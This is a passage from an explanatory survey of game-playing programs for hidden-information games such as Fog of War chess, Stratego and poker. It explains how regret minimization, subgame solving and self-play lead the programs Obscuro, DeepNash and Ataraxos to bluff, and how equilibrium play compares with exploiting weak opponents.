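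*Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* reports ratings for 16 combinations of the settings, each based on 250 games against each of several publicly available programs. Penumbra's rating fell from 1711 with both settings at zero to 1666 with both at 30%, which corresponds to scoring about 44% against the version with both at zero. Each rating has a margin of error of about 19 points, so most of the smaller differences between settings could be due to chance.

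In the test, high levels of caution and paranoia did not help against these opponents. They were existing programs that did not adjust to Penumbra's habits, so it could take risks that a more adaptable opponent would learn to punish. Penumbra's search looks for a best response to the opponent it expects to face rather than an equilibrium.

A more accurate model of the opponent did not always help either. Penumbra can recognise certain programs by name and predict their moves with a neural network trained on their games. But against StockyInference, one of these programs, it did best when it did not recognise its opponent and predicted the moves of a generic strong player. Overestimating an opponent's skill may therefore do less harm than overestimating what the opponent can see, although this is only one case.

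A program can also play Reconnaissance Blind Chess well without modelling the opponent's knowledge. *Knowledge Modelling, Strategy Designing, and Agent Engineering for Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, by Stöhr, Wang and Huang, describes StrangeFish, which won a 2019 tournament by evaluating possible positions with an ordinary chess engine. It rated each move by a mixture of its best, worst and average results, combined with some rules of thumb for the game. Its successor, StrangeFish2, came first in a 2022 competition with a rating of 1762, and Penumbra came fourth with 1621. These programs differ in many other ways, including how they choose where to look, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of their assumptions about the opponent.

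### Teaching a tree search to bluff

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating many games, spending more of them on the moves that have done well so far. Whitehouse, Peter Cowling and Edward Powley developed *information-set Monte Carlo tree search*, a version for games with hidden information. It combines the results for all the positions a player cannot tell apart, instead of building a separate tree for each sampled position. This removes a major source of strategy fusion.

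The basic version still cannot bluff. Each simulated game starts from a position that fits everything the program knows, including its own hidden cards or pieces. Those cards or pieces are the same in every simulation, so the simulated opponent learns the best reply to them as if it had seen them.

In some games, what a program assumes the opponent knows hardly matters. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces, the program won 30 of 64 games against human players, several of whom were experienced. Whitehouse also found that it played well in card games where a strong hand wins whatever the opponents know.

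The assumption did more damage in a version of noughts and crosses on a four-by-four board, in which players do not see each other's moves and need four in a row. Beyond about 1.5 seconds a move, extra time made the program weaker relative to one that solved sampled positions as open games. Whitehouse explains that, with more time, the program searched thoroughly enough to find that the game was lost against an opponent with so much information. Every move then looked equally bad, so it played at random. The sampling program assumed that both players could see everything, which was also wrong but did not make the game look hopeless.

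One remedy is to vary the program's own hidden information in the simulations, but if every simulation uses a random hand, the program plans as if it will forget its real cards after the current move. Whitehouse instead uses *self-determinization*, in which some simulations give the program cards or pieces it does not have but that the opponent thinks it might. The program has to divide its time between these simulations and those that start from the real situation.

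In the betting game, if Ann's hand is weak in every simulation, the simulated Bob learns to call every bet, so her bluffs fail. If some simulations give her a strong hand, he has to reply the same way whether or not she is bluffing. Suppose a fifth of the bets he faces are bluffs. Calling then earns him 2 × 1/5 − 1 × 4/5 = −0.4 on average, so he learns to fold. Ann's simulated bluffs now succeed, and the program starts to bluff more. If it bluffs too often, Bob learns to call again.

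Whitehouse also addressed non-locality by having the program infer the hidden state from the opponent's moves. During its search, the program records how often a simulated opponent chooses each move from each possible hidden state. When the real opponent moves, the program gives more weight to the states from which the simulated opponent often chose that move. Ann's bet, for example, would lead Bob's program to assign a higher probability to her having a strong hand.

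Whitehouse's main test was The Resistance, a game in which a few players are secretly spies and the others try to identify them from their decisions. A spy program that assumes everyone already knows who the spies are has no reason to act like an innocent player. Self-determinization makes the program an innocent player in some simulations, so it can learn what the others would conclude from each move.

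Whitehouse reports that these changes significantly improve play in games where bluffing and inference from moves are important. However, the method does not converge to an equilibrium, so a program using it may still bluff too often or too rarely. Penumbra gives its simulated opponent slightly too much information, because the true position is always among those the opponent considers possible. Obscuro also models an opponent who is uncertain about the position, but it aims for equilibrium play.

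## How programs come to bluff

Obscuro, DeepNash and Ataraxos have no built-in rule for bluffing. All three look for a strategy that would still work against an opponent who knew it, and in games with hidden information such a strategy usually includes bluffs. Obscuro works out nearly all of its strategy during the game, DeepNash worked out its strategy in training, and Ataraxos does part of the work in training and part during the game.

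### How regret leads to a bluff

Suppose two programs play Ann and Bob in the betting game over and over, adjusting their strategies each time. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more the player would have earned so far by always taking that action than by using the strategies it did. In *regret matching*, the player's new strategy is to choose each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret. If betting has a regret of 3 and checking has a regret of 1, the player bets three quarters of the time.

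The pot and the bet are both 1, and Ann always bets her strong hands. If Bob calls with probability c, Ann earns an average of 1 − 2c by bluffing with a weak hand and 0 by checking it. If Ann bluffs with probability x, then over one strong hand and one weak one, Bob loses 1 to the strong hand by calling and wins an average of 2x from the weak one. His total from calling is therefore 2x − 1, compared with 0 from folding.

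Ann starts out never bluffing and Bob starts out never calling. In each round Ann adjusts, and then Bob adjusts to her new strategy:

| Round | Ann's regret for bluffing | Ann's regret for checking | Ann bluffs | Bob's regret for calling | Bob's regret for folding | Bob calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
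| 3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In the first round, Bob folds to every bet, so a bluff would have earned Ann 1, while her checks earned nothing. Her bluffing probability jumps from 0 to 1. Calling would now earn Bob 1, because Ann always bluffs, so he switches to calling every time.

In the second round, Ann's bluffs lose 1 each. Checking would have been better by 1, so her two regrets are now equal and she bluffs half the time. Bob does equally well by calling or folding against that, so nothing changes for him. In the third round, Ann still loses money on her bluffs and cuts them to a quarter, and Bob starts to fold again.

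If they carry on, Ann's bluffing probability falls to 0.14 in the fourth round and is back up to 0.81 by the tenth. But her average over the start and the first ten rounds is 0.47, close to the equilibrium frequency of 1/2. Bob's average is 0.44, and his equilibrium frequency is also 1/2.

A theorem that Schmid sets out explains why the averages approach equilibrium. Ann's regret measures how much more she could have earned by sticking to one action against everything Bob did, which is the same as playing it against his average strategy. If her regret per round is tiny, no reply to that average would have earned her much more than she got, and the same is true for Bob. So when both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than the sum of their two regrets per round by switching. With regret matching, the upper limit on regret per round after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so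 a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

Schmid warns that cruder forms of self-play can fail. If each player always switches to a best response to the other's last strategy, Ann cycles between never and always bluffing, and Bob between never and always calling. Each spends half the time at each extreme, which happens to be the right average for a bet of 1. But they cycle the same way for a bet of 2, when Ann should bluff with two thirds of her weak hands and Bob should call a third of the time.

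Larger games have many information sets, and a complete plan for all of them is too large to treat as a single action. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published *counterfactual regret minimization*, which runs regret matching separately at each information set. It weights each situation by how likely the opponent and chance are to allow it if the player does everything possible to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so reducing regret at each set is enough to limit it for the whole game.

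The program adds up what Ann's weak hands would have earned, and nothing in this calculation represents the idea of misleading Bob. The bluff appears because Bob has to respond to weak and strong bets in the same way.

The method has to store numbers for every information set. According to Perolat and colleagues, programmers have managed this for games with up to about 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, but Stratego has far more. Programs for bigger games must either work on only the part of the game they have reached or replace the stored numbers with a neural network.

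### Solving only the rest of the game

*Subgame solving* means computing a strategy during play for the rest of the game. In ordinary chess, a program can analyse the current position without considering how it arose, but this doesn't work in games with hidden information. Suppose Ann has bet, and Bob solves the rest of the game assuming that a third of her bets are bluffs. Under that assumption, calling and folding both earn him nothing on average, so "always fold" is a correct solution. But if he always folds, Ann can bluff with every weak hand.

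Zhang and Sandholm describe a remedy that Burch, Johanson and Bowling published in 2014. The program adds an imaginary option to the subgame that lets Ann leave and take what her hand was worth under the old strategy, which is 0 for a weak hand and 1.5 for a strong one. She does better by staying in with weak hands if Bob calls less than half the time, and with strong hands if he calls more than half the time. Only calling exactly half the time gives her no reason to stay, so the program finds the right frequency.

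Theorists call a method like this *safe* because, if the program solves the subgame exactly, its new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. But the program has to list every hand Ann might hold, and in other games that list can be enormous.

### Common knowledge

Something is *common knowledge* if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The positions that matter for a safe solution form the *common-knowledge set*, the smallest set of positions that both players commonly know to contain the true one. It consists of the true position, every position that at least one player cannot tell apart from it, every position that at least one player cannot tell apart from one of those, and so on until there are no more to add.

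In two-player Texas hold'em, the common-knowledge set has at most about 1.6 million members, one for each way of dealing two cards to each player. A computer can hold that many in memory. In the Fog of War chess position with all sixteen pawns blocked, each side can arrange its other pieces in about 2 billion ways. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of these arrangements, or about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions.

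The set also connects positions that no player would confuse. Zhang and Sandholm compare two games after each player has made two moves. In one, White has brought out both knights and Black has pushed two pawns. In the other, Black's queen is already on h4. A chain of nine steps links them, and each step joins two positions that one of the players cannot tell apart. If the first position is the true one, then everyone knows that it is not the second. That statement stays true with "everyone knows" repeated up to eight times, but is false with nine.

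### How Obscuro chooses a move

Before each move, Obscuro updates a list of every position that fits what it has seen. The list usually has no more than a million entries, few enough to store in memory but too many to analyse. Obscuro therefore starts with the positions on the list that its last calculation covered. If there are fewer than 256, it adds others at random. It builds a subgame from these positions and the part of its previous calculation that is still relevant.

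The bishop capture on d6 shows which positions Obscuro keeps. White knew the exact position, but Obscuro also has to consider the positions that Black could not tell apart from it, such as one with the white queen on d1, because Black must reply the same way in all of them. Suppose, as an invented detail, that Black has a knight on b8 and that, with the queen on d1, White could not tell whether the knight was on b8 or a6. A full analysis would include the position with the queen on d1 and the knight on a6, because White would have to allow for it if the queen were on d1. Obscuro drops this position because White knows that Black can see the knight and has ruled the position out.

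Obscuro generally drops a position if it can infer that the opponent has ruled it out. This keeps the subgame small, however large the common-knowledge set is. But Obscuro may misjudge what it would have done in the positions it keeps. In the example, it works out White's play with the queen on d1 as if White knew where the knight was.

Obscuro then solves the subgame with a faster variant of regret matching while extending it. One processor thread improves the strategies and two others add new positions. To decide where to add them, Obscuro has one player follow its current strategy while the other also tries moves it has neglected, and the players swap roles after each addition. Lines of play that neither player would enter can stay unexplored.

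Stockfish 14, a program for ordinary chess, estimates the value of each new position as if both players could see everything. Any benefit from the fog therefore has to come from moves inside the subgame, which extends an average of 10.7 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. This is more than deep enough to cover the bishop capture, because Black has to decide on the next move whether to take the bishop.

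When a decision first enters the subgame, Obscuro starts with the move Stockfish rates highest. A capture that loses a bishop for a pawn would therefore normally start with a probability of zero, like Ann's bluff. But Black must choose one reply for all the positions that look the same to Black, and in some of them taking the bishop loses the queen. Once Black takes the bishop less often, White's regret for not capturing grows, and the capture enters White's strategy.

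This can happen only if the subgame contains positions that Black would confuse with the real one. In the positions it adds at random, Obscuro assumes that the opponent knows where every piece is, so it probably underrates bluffs there, as a program that assumes an all-seeing opponent does.

### Longer bluffs and the missing guarantee

Zhang and Sandholm's *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) presented the previous best program for the game. The program considered what it would have done in positions that only the opponent thought possible, but it kept its strategy there unchanged from the previous calculation. It also stopped looking further ahead from those positions, so it could find only bluffs that worked within a few moves.

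Obscuro recalculates its strategy in those positions and keeps extending its search from them. This matters for bluffs that last several moves. If White leaves the bishop on d6, Black gets another chance to take it next turn, knowing what White has just done. White's next move keeps the bluff going only if White would also have played it with the queen on d1. To find such a move, the program has to keep working out what it would do with the queen on d1.

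Neither program is guaranteed to be safe in general. The 2021 paper gives an example in which its method makes a strategy worse, although the method always reduced exploitability in tests on medium-sized games. The paper also describes extra restrictions that guarantee safety. Weiming Liu and colleagues found another safe version in 2023, but it drops every position that the program itself can rule out, including the one with the queen on d1. Zhang and Sandholm rejected this version for Obscuro because it would have prevented long bluffs.

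Safety is also hard to define for Obscuro, because a safe method is guaranteed to do no worse than an existing strategy for the whole game, and Obscuro has only its calculation from the previous move. Within its own subgame, Obscuro's strategies typically fall short of equilibrium by about half a pawn. In the toy model of the bishop capture, the fog was worth between 0.2 and 0.67 pawns to White, so a half-pawn error could easily lead Obscuro to bluff at the wrong frequency.

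### Less randomness, better results

After computing a strategy, Obscuro chooses randomly among at most the three most likely moves. It excludes any move, other than the most likely one, that dropped out of the strategy at some point in the second half of its thinking time. If the new strategy's expected result is worse than the one Obscuro had calculated before the turn, it plays the most likely move. The three-move limit applies to each calculation separately, and calculations vary a little from game to game, so Obscuro still used six different first moves as White over 10,000 games.

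Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. Running on an ordinary desktop computer, it won 97 of 100 games against people with a wide range of ratings, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4.

Zhang and Sandholm also played Obscuro against versions of itself with one part changed:

| Change to the other version | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
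| No limit on randomness | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Frozen strategies, as in the 2021 program | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Both players explore when the subgame grows | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| A simple formula instead of Stockfish | 1,000 | 81.9% |

Many of the rare moves in an unfinished calculation are there by accident, and playing them does more harm than the added unpredictability does good. This helps explain the first result, which may seem odd because an opponent can guess a predictable player's hidden moves. The opponent in this test also had no way to learn Obscuro's habits, so the match shows how much it hurts to play bad moves at random, but not how much Obscuro loses by being easier to predict.

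The second result is the most relevant to bluffing, because the change affects what Obscuro assumes it would have done in positions it knows are not the real one. A player has to judge this well to bluff at the right frequency. But better judgement in those positions could also help Obscuro avoid traps or hide its pieces, so bluffs may not account for all of the improvement.

Obscuro still scored 55.0% against the 2021 program when it used a simple formula in place of Stockfish. The formula counts only the value of the pieces and the number of squares each player can see. Obscuro's search therefore accounts for some of its strength, but good evaluation of ordinary chess positions accounts for a lot of it too.

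### DeepNash's training

DeepNash did no search. Its neural network looked at the board and gave a probability for each move.

Simple self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies, as Ann and Bob did. DeepNash's training prevented this by penalizing each player for straying from a reference strategy. Once the players' strategies stopped changing, those strategies became the new reference, and the process repeated.

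Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, the coin game described earlier. Both players' reference strategies choose left 99.9% of the time. Bob wants to match Ann's choice and she wants to avoid his, so without a penalty each would keep changing strategy in response to the other. With the penalty, Bob settles at choosing left 89.6% of the time and Ann at 26.3%. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty has changed the game. When these strategies become the new references, the players settle at about 47% and 39%. Further repetitions bring both closer to 50%.

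A neural network of this kind gives every legal move some probability, however bad. Perolat and colleagues therefore trained DeepNash to discard very unlikely moves and added further filters in real games. Like Obscuro, DeepNash randomised less than its raw strategy would have.

In 2022 DeepNash was the strongest Stratego program and ranked in the top three on the Gravon site. However, Sokota and colleagues point out that most of the strongest players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

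### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues described Ataraxos in a 2025 paper, which they revised in 2026. The program uses one network to arrange its pieces and another, the policy network, to choose moves and predict who will win. Both start with no knowledge of strategy and learn from self-play, becoming more likely to repeat choices that led to wins.

The training also rewards randomness. This reward starts strong and shrinks over time, as does the size of each change to the network. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the reward too quickly, the program improved fast and then stopped improving. Its play had become too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, the program did not get strong enough.

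A third network, the belief network, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It learned from Ataraxos's self-play games, in which the pieces' true identities were available. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible boards that fit the game so far. Ataraxos then tries each candidate move on these boards, uses the policy network to play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the predicted results.

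This resembles the older method of sampling positions and solving each as if all the pieces were visible, but the simulated opponent sees only what a real opponent would see. If Ataraxos sends a hidden Scout after an 8, the simulated opponent responds as it would to any unknown piece that moved that way. Because that piece might be a 10, the chase can succeed in the simulation, and the program can rate the bluff as worth making.

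The search could also go badly wrong. Suppose the simulated opponent calls bluffs 49% of the time in a situation where 50% is correct. Bluffing then looks slightly better than not bluffing, and a program that simply picked the best-looking move would bluff every time. Ataraxos avoids this by making only a limited change to the policy network's probabilities and then drawing its move from the result. Sokota and colleagues measured how much this matters, using ratings on which a 100-point lead means scoring about 64%:

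| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 2095 |
| With search | 2218 |
| With search that may stray freely from the policy network | 1733 |
| With search, but assuming the opponent's setup and moves were random | 2148 |

Search without the restriction was far worse than no search. According to Sokota and colleagues, it exploited quirks in the policy network that other opponents did not share. The last row shows that the program also benefits from drawing conclusions from the opponent's moves, although the margins of error for 2218 and 2148 overlap slightly.

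Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. It beat Niemeijer 15–1, with 4 draws, and won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each player has only eight pieces. They describe it as a game that demands more risk-taking and bluffing than the full one. The program played four series of 50 games against three of the top four players:

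| Opponent | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | Without search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | Without search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Without search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a very similar program when the last series began, and he did worse in it.

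### A real-time game without search

Generals.io is an online game in which two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general, whose location is hidden at first. Players see only their own squares, the adjacent ones, and a scoreboard of each side's total army and territory. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned the game with a simpler method than DeepNash or Ataraxos. It played only against the current version of itself, with a reward for winning, a penalty for losing and a bonus for staying unpredictable. An untrained program almost never found the enemy general by chance, so training began with the generals a few squares apart and gradually increased the distance. The program uses no search when it plays.

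Over two months on the public ladder, the program won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, 189–67 and 32–18.

The version that played these games used a running average of the network's settings over roughly the last thousand training steps. After the early stages of training, this averaged network always beat the latest one, by a mean of 65 rating points. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets. Regret matching also relies on an average, but it averages strategies, and there is no comparable theorem for averaging a network's settings.

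Straka and colleagues found a component of the network that seems to track the enemy general. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, the component focused most strongly on the correct three-by-three block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This suggests that the program infers what its opponent is hiding, but it is little evidence of how well the program hides things itself. Straka and colleagues mention feints and attacks through the fog as part of the game, but they did not measure how often the program used them or whether they worked.

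### Good bluffing or strong play overall

The win rates of all these programs reflect many skills besides bluffing. Obscuro calculates chess tactics well, and players who studied Ataraxos also praised its defence and its handling of endings.

A player can even win while bluffing too often or too rarely, because a bad bluffing frequency, like Ann's if she never bluffs, may do no harm until the opponent exploits it. The matches against Niemeijer are therefore better evidence of how well Ataraxos bluffs than games against strangers, because he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt and he had time to look for weaknesses.

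But errors in bluffing frequency are hard to detect. If a program bluffs in half of its attacks of a certain kind when it should bluff in a third, an opponent would have to challenge about 30 such attacks to be reasonably sure something was wrong. Niemeijer is unlikely to have seen that many similar attacks in 20 games of Stratego. His 100 games of Barrage gave him a better chance, and the results suggest the program had no large weakness he could find, in its bluffing or anything else.

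Players noticed that Ataraxos bluffs differently from people. According to Sokota and colleagues, it uses some bluffs less often than humans do, and others that humans consider much too risky. Players also found its pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they move. These are the players' impressions, without counts of how often each bluff occurred or succeeded.

Exploitability would be a more direct test, but Perolat and colleagues say that computing a best response is impractical in a game as large as Stratego. It would be easier to collect the captures that the opponent could have punished, and count how often the capturing piece was protected and how often the opponent took it. If the bluffing is close to equilibrium, both choices should do about equally well on average in positions where the opponent sometimes takes the piece and sometimes leaves it. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs.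 Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all 20 games, but Obscuro's 10,000 games against itself would be more useful because the sample is larger.

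## How exploitative play differs from equilibrium play

Obscuro, DeepNash and Ataraxos aim for equilibrium, so they may win less from a weak opponent than they could. The betting game between Ann and Bob is small enough to show how much less a player can win this way, and what it would risk by trying to win more.

### A defender who makes mistakes

The pot and the bet are both 1. In equilibrium, Ann bets every strong hand and half of her weak ones, Bob calls half the time, and she averages 0.75 a round.

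Suppose Bob is timid and calls only 30% of the time. Ann's strong bets now earn 1.3 on average instead of 1.5, because he calls fewer of them, while her bluffs earn 0.4 instead of 0. She makes two strong bets for every bluff, so the two changes cancel and she still averages 0.75. If she knows he is timid, she should bluff with every weak hand, which raises her average to 0.85. But if Bob then starts calling every bet, her average drops to 0.5, the same as if they played with the cards face up.

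Ann can also exploit Bob if he calls too often. If he calls 70% of the time, her equilibrium strategy again earns 0.75, but she could earn 0.85 by never bluffing. If he responded by folding to every bet, she would then earn only 0.5.

| | Bob never calls | Calls 30% | Calls 50% | Calls 70% | Always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann never bluffs | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Ann bluffs with half her weak hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
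| Ann always bluffs | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

Ann earns the same in every column with the equilibrium strategy, so she gains nothing from Bob's mistakes about how often to call. If she always bluffs, she gains 0.1 a round while Bob stays timid but loses 0.25 a round once he calls everything. She gains overall only if he stays timid for more than five rounds in seven.

### Which mistakes equilibrium play punishes

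Other mistakes hurt the opponent even if Ann never adjusts. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a test for these, which it credits to Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm. An opponent's strategy is a *gift* if there is an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. This matches Ferguson and Ferguson's definition of a mistake. Bob's calling 30% of the time is not a gift, because calling, folding and any mixture of the two do equally well against Ann's equilibrium strategy.

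Kuhn's three-card poker has room for both sorts of error. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated what an equilibrium strategy earns there against several fixed, flawed opponents, and what a best response to each would earn. These are averages per hand over both seats, so two equilibrium players would each score 0:

| The opponent's habits | Equilibrium strategy earns | Best response earns |
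|---|---|---|
| Always bluffs with the 1 and always calls with the 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Never bluffs and never calls with the 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Often calls with the 1 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Always bets or calls with the 2, never bets the 3, and folds it to 40% of bets | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| Never bets, and folds every card to a bet | 0.144 | 1 |

The opponents in the top two rows bluff and call at the wrong rates, but they lose nothing to an equilibrium strategy because an equilibrium player would sometimes make each of their moves too. Calling with the 1 can never win, and folding the 3 gives up a certain win, so the equilibrium player profits from those errors without looking for them. That profit can still be much less than the most a player could win. Against someone who folds everything, betting every hand wins 1 each time, and the equilibrium strategy wins about a seventh of that.

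The amount a player wins also depends on which equilibrium strategy the player uses. Against the opponent who folds everything, a first player using Kuhn's γ = 1 strategy bluffs a third of the time when holding the 1 and wins an average of 2/9 per hand, while one using γ = 0 never opens with a bet and breaks even on average.

An equilibrium strategy can fail to exploit even a very large mistake. Farina (2021), in *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements*, gives the example of Guess-the-Ace, a game by Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen. A dealer shuffles a deck. The first player can end the game at once, or offer the second player $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. The first player should end the game. Since the second player then never guesses, any plan for guessing is part of an equilibrium, even always saying "ace of spades".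 If the first player makes the offer by mistake, that plan wins about $19 on average, compared with about $981 for saying "not the ace of spades".

Theorists deal with this by *refining* equilibrium, which means adding conditions that rule out the foolish plans. A common condition is that a strategy must still make sense if players make every possible mistake with some tiny probability. In Guess-the-Ace, the second player must then prepare for the offer and will say "not the ace". In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm assume that only the opponent makes such mistakes, since a program can carry out its plan exactly. In their tests, which included an endgame from a poker match between a program and professionals, the refined strategies tended to do better than ordinary equilibrium strategies against imperfect opponents. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form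 Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) shows how to efficiently compute a version in which players make more harmful mistakes much more rarely than less harmful ones.

A refinement can only choose among equilibria, though. Ann has just one equilibrium strategy in the betting game, so no refinement will earn her more than 0.75 from a timid Bob. To earn more, she has to know or guess that he is timid.

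### A rook sacrifice that depends on the opponent

Zhang and Sandholm discuss the same choice in Fog of War chess, using an endgame from Obscuro's games against itself. White is slightly behind in material, and they assume White knows the exact position. White captures on e6 with a rook, and the black king takes the rook. White's bishop can now attack the king from c4 or h3. If White picks between these squares at random, White wins immediately half the time against any opponent. If the attack fails, White is three points behind in material.

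The sacrifice is probably White's best move against a perfect opponent. But White would probably win the endgame against a much weaker opponent anyway, so a sacrifice with only even odds of winning would be a worse choice.

In an invented example, White can play on quietly and win with probability w, or try a sacrifice that works half the time. If White still wins with probability f after the sacrifice fails, the sacrifice wins with probability 1/2 + f/2. Against a strong player, if w is 0.4 and f is 0.1, the sacrifice wins 55% of the time and is clearly better. Against a beginner, if w is 0.9 and f is 0.6, the sacrifice wins 80% of the time, so White should play on quietly.

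White exploits a weak player cautiously, by declining a gamble and waiting for mistakes, whereas Ann exploits a timid Bob in the betting game by taking more risks. White's danger also differs from Ann's, because if the supposed beginner turns out to be an expert, White has passed up a 55% chance for a 40% one.

The same issue arises when Obscuro, playing Black, risks losing in two moves by answering c4 with d5 and then leaving its king open to a queen on a4. If it plays d5 as rarely as it does in self-play and then leaves its king open one time in 21, as in the rough calculation for this opening, anyone playing White could win this way about once in 2,300 games. An equilibrium player accepts this risk because a strong opponent could predict Black's replies if it never did. A beginner is unlikely to exploit that predictability, so Zhang and Sandholm call the gamble a needless risk against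 opponents below a certain level.

### Whether to ignore who the opponent is

Obscuro plays the same way against every opponent. Zhang and Sandholm chose this deliberately, following most earlier programs that beat the best humans. They accept that a program designed to exploit weak players might do better against those players.

Obscuro seems to have lost little by not tailoring its play to its opponents. It won 97 of its 100 games against players rated from 1450 to 2006, so a program tailored to them could have won at most three more. A chess win counts the same however badly the loser played, but in poker the size of the profit matters, and a player who wins 0.144 a hand when 1 a hand was available has missed most of the possible profit. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, call equilibrium play overly conservative against opponents of limited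 rationality.

AlphaExploitem, a neural network built by Murgoci and colleagues, gives an idea of how much a program can gain by knowing its opponent. It can read the record of earlier hands against the same player. In Kuhn poker, it earned an average of 0.38 a hand against the seven flawed opponents it had trained against, close to the 0.41 that a best response to each would have earned. When the record was hidden, it earned 0.09, about as much as an equilibrium strategy. Against seven unfamiliar opponents, it earned 0.10 with the record and 0.03 without it, while best responses would have earned 0.20. Much of its success therefore depended on having met the same opponents in training.

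Thirteen of the 14 opponents used a fixed strategy, and the other switched between two strategies every 50 hands. None of them reacted to AlphaExploitem's play, but people would. Farina gives this as the reason for playing an equilibrium against professional poker players, who quickly exploit a flawed strategy.

Bob could pretend to be timid. As long as Ann plays her equilibrium strategy, she averages 0.75 whatever he does, so he loses nothing by calling only 30% of the time. If she concludes that he is timid and starts bluffing with every weak hand, he can call every bet and hold her average to 0.5. An opponent can safely fake any mistake that loses nothing against an equilibrium strategy.

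Ann could also mistake luck for a habit. If Bob calls six bets out of 20, he seems to call 30% of the time, but if he actually calls half the time, he would still call six or fewer about 6% of the time. Bluffing more in response would not hurt Ann immediately, since every bluffing frequency earns 0.75 when Bob calls half the time. It would hurt her if he noticed the extra bluffs, or if he really called more than half the time. In large games, the evidence is much thinner. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that a program may see very few of an opponent's decisions compared with the number of situations in the game.

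*StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents, warns that a best response to an inaccurate model of an opponent can be highly exploitable. This is why Ataraxos became much weaker when its search could depart freely from its trained strategy.

The case for ignoring the opponent's identity is strongest when opponents are skilled, adapt quickly and play few games, as in Obscuro's 20 games against the top-ranked human. It is weaker over thousands of hands of poker against someone whose strategy never changes. A program can also use information about its opponents without trying to exploit them. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that Obscuro might improve if it chose which possible positions to analyse using a model of how opponents behave, rather than at random.

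### Is the bishop capture exploitative?

Zhang and Sandholm use "exploiting" in its everyday sense when they write that White's capture on d6 is "exploiting the fact" that Black can't safely recapture. In the technical sense, exploitative play profits from a particular opponent's mistakes, and Black has not made one.

One test is to suppose that Black has read White's program and knows exactly how often it bluffs. In the toy model where the queen protects the bishop a fifth of the time, White still gains an average of 0.6 pawns a game against this Black, compared with 0.2 if Black can see the board. White keeps its profit because Black still can't see whether the bishop is protected. If White bluffed every time, Black could use the same knowledge to take the bishop every time, and White would lose an average of 0.2 pawns.

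A program that has detected that its opponent never recaptures and a program that bluffs at the equilibrium rate may both make the capture with the queen elsewhere. They differ in how often they do so and in whether that frequency would change against a different opponent. Obscuro would make the capture equally often against any opponent.

### An opponent who never recaptures

Suppose Black always leaves the bishop alone. If the queen protects the bishop half the time, this is correct, and White wins a pawn every time without departing from equilibrium.

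If the queen protects the bishop only a fifth of the time, Black should take the bishop in a third of the games, so never taking it is a mistake. White's equilibrium strategy doesn't profit from this mistake and still averages 0.6 pawns, because Black misses chances to win bishops but also avoids losing queens. White can raise the average to 1 by capturing every time. This is exploitative play, since it would average −0.2 against a Black who always took the bishop.

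If Black took the bishop in the first situation against equilibrium play, White would win 7 pawns half the time and lose 2 the other half, for an average of 2.5 instead of 1. The recapture is a mistake there but harmless in another position because White bluffs at a different rate.

### A program that only approximates equilibrium

Suppose a program playing Ann is meant to play the equilibrium strategy, but a small error makes it bluff with 60% of its weak hands instead of 50%. Against the timid Bob who calls 30% of the time, it averages 0.77, which is more than the equilibrium strategy earns. The program is still not playing exploitatively, because it would bluff at the same rate against anyone. Against a Bob who always calls, it averages 0.70.

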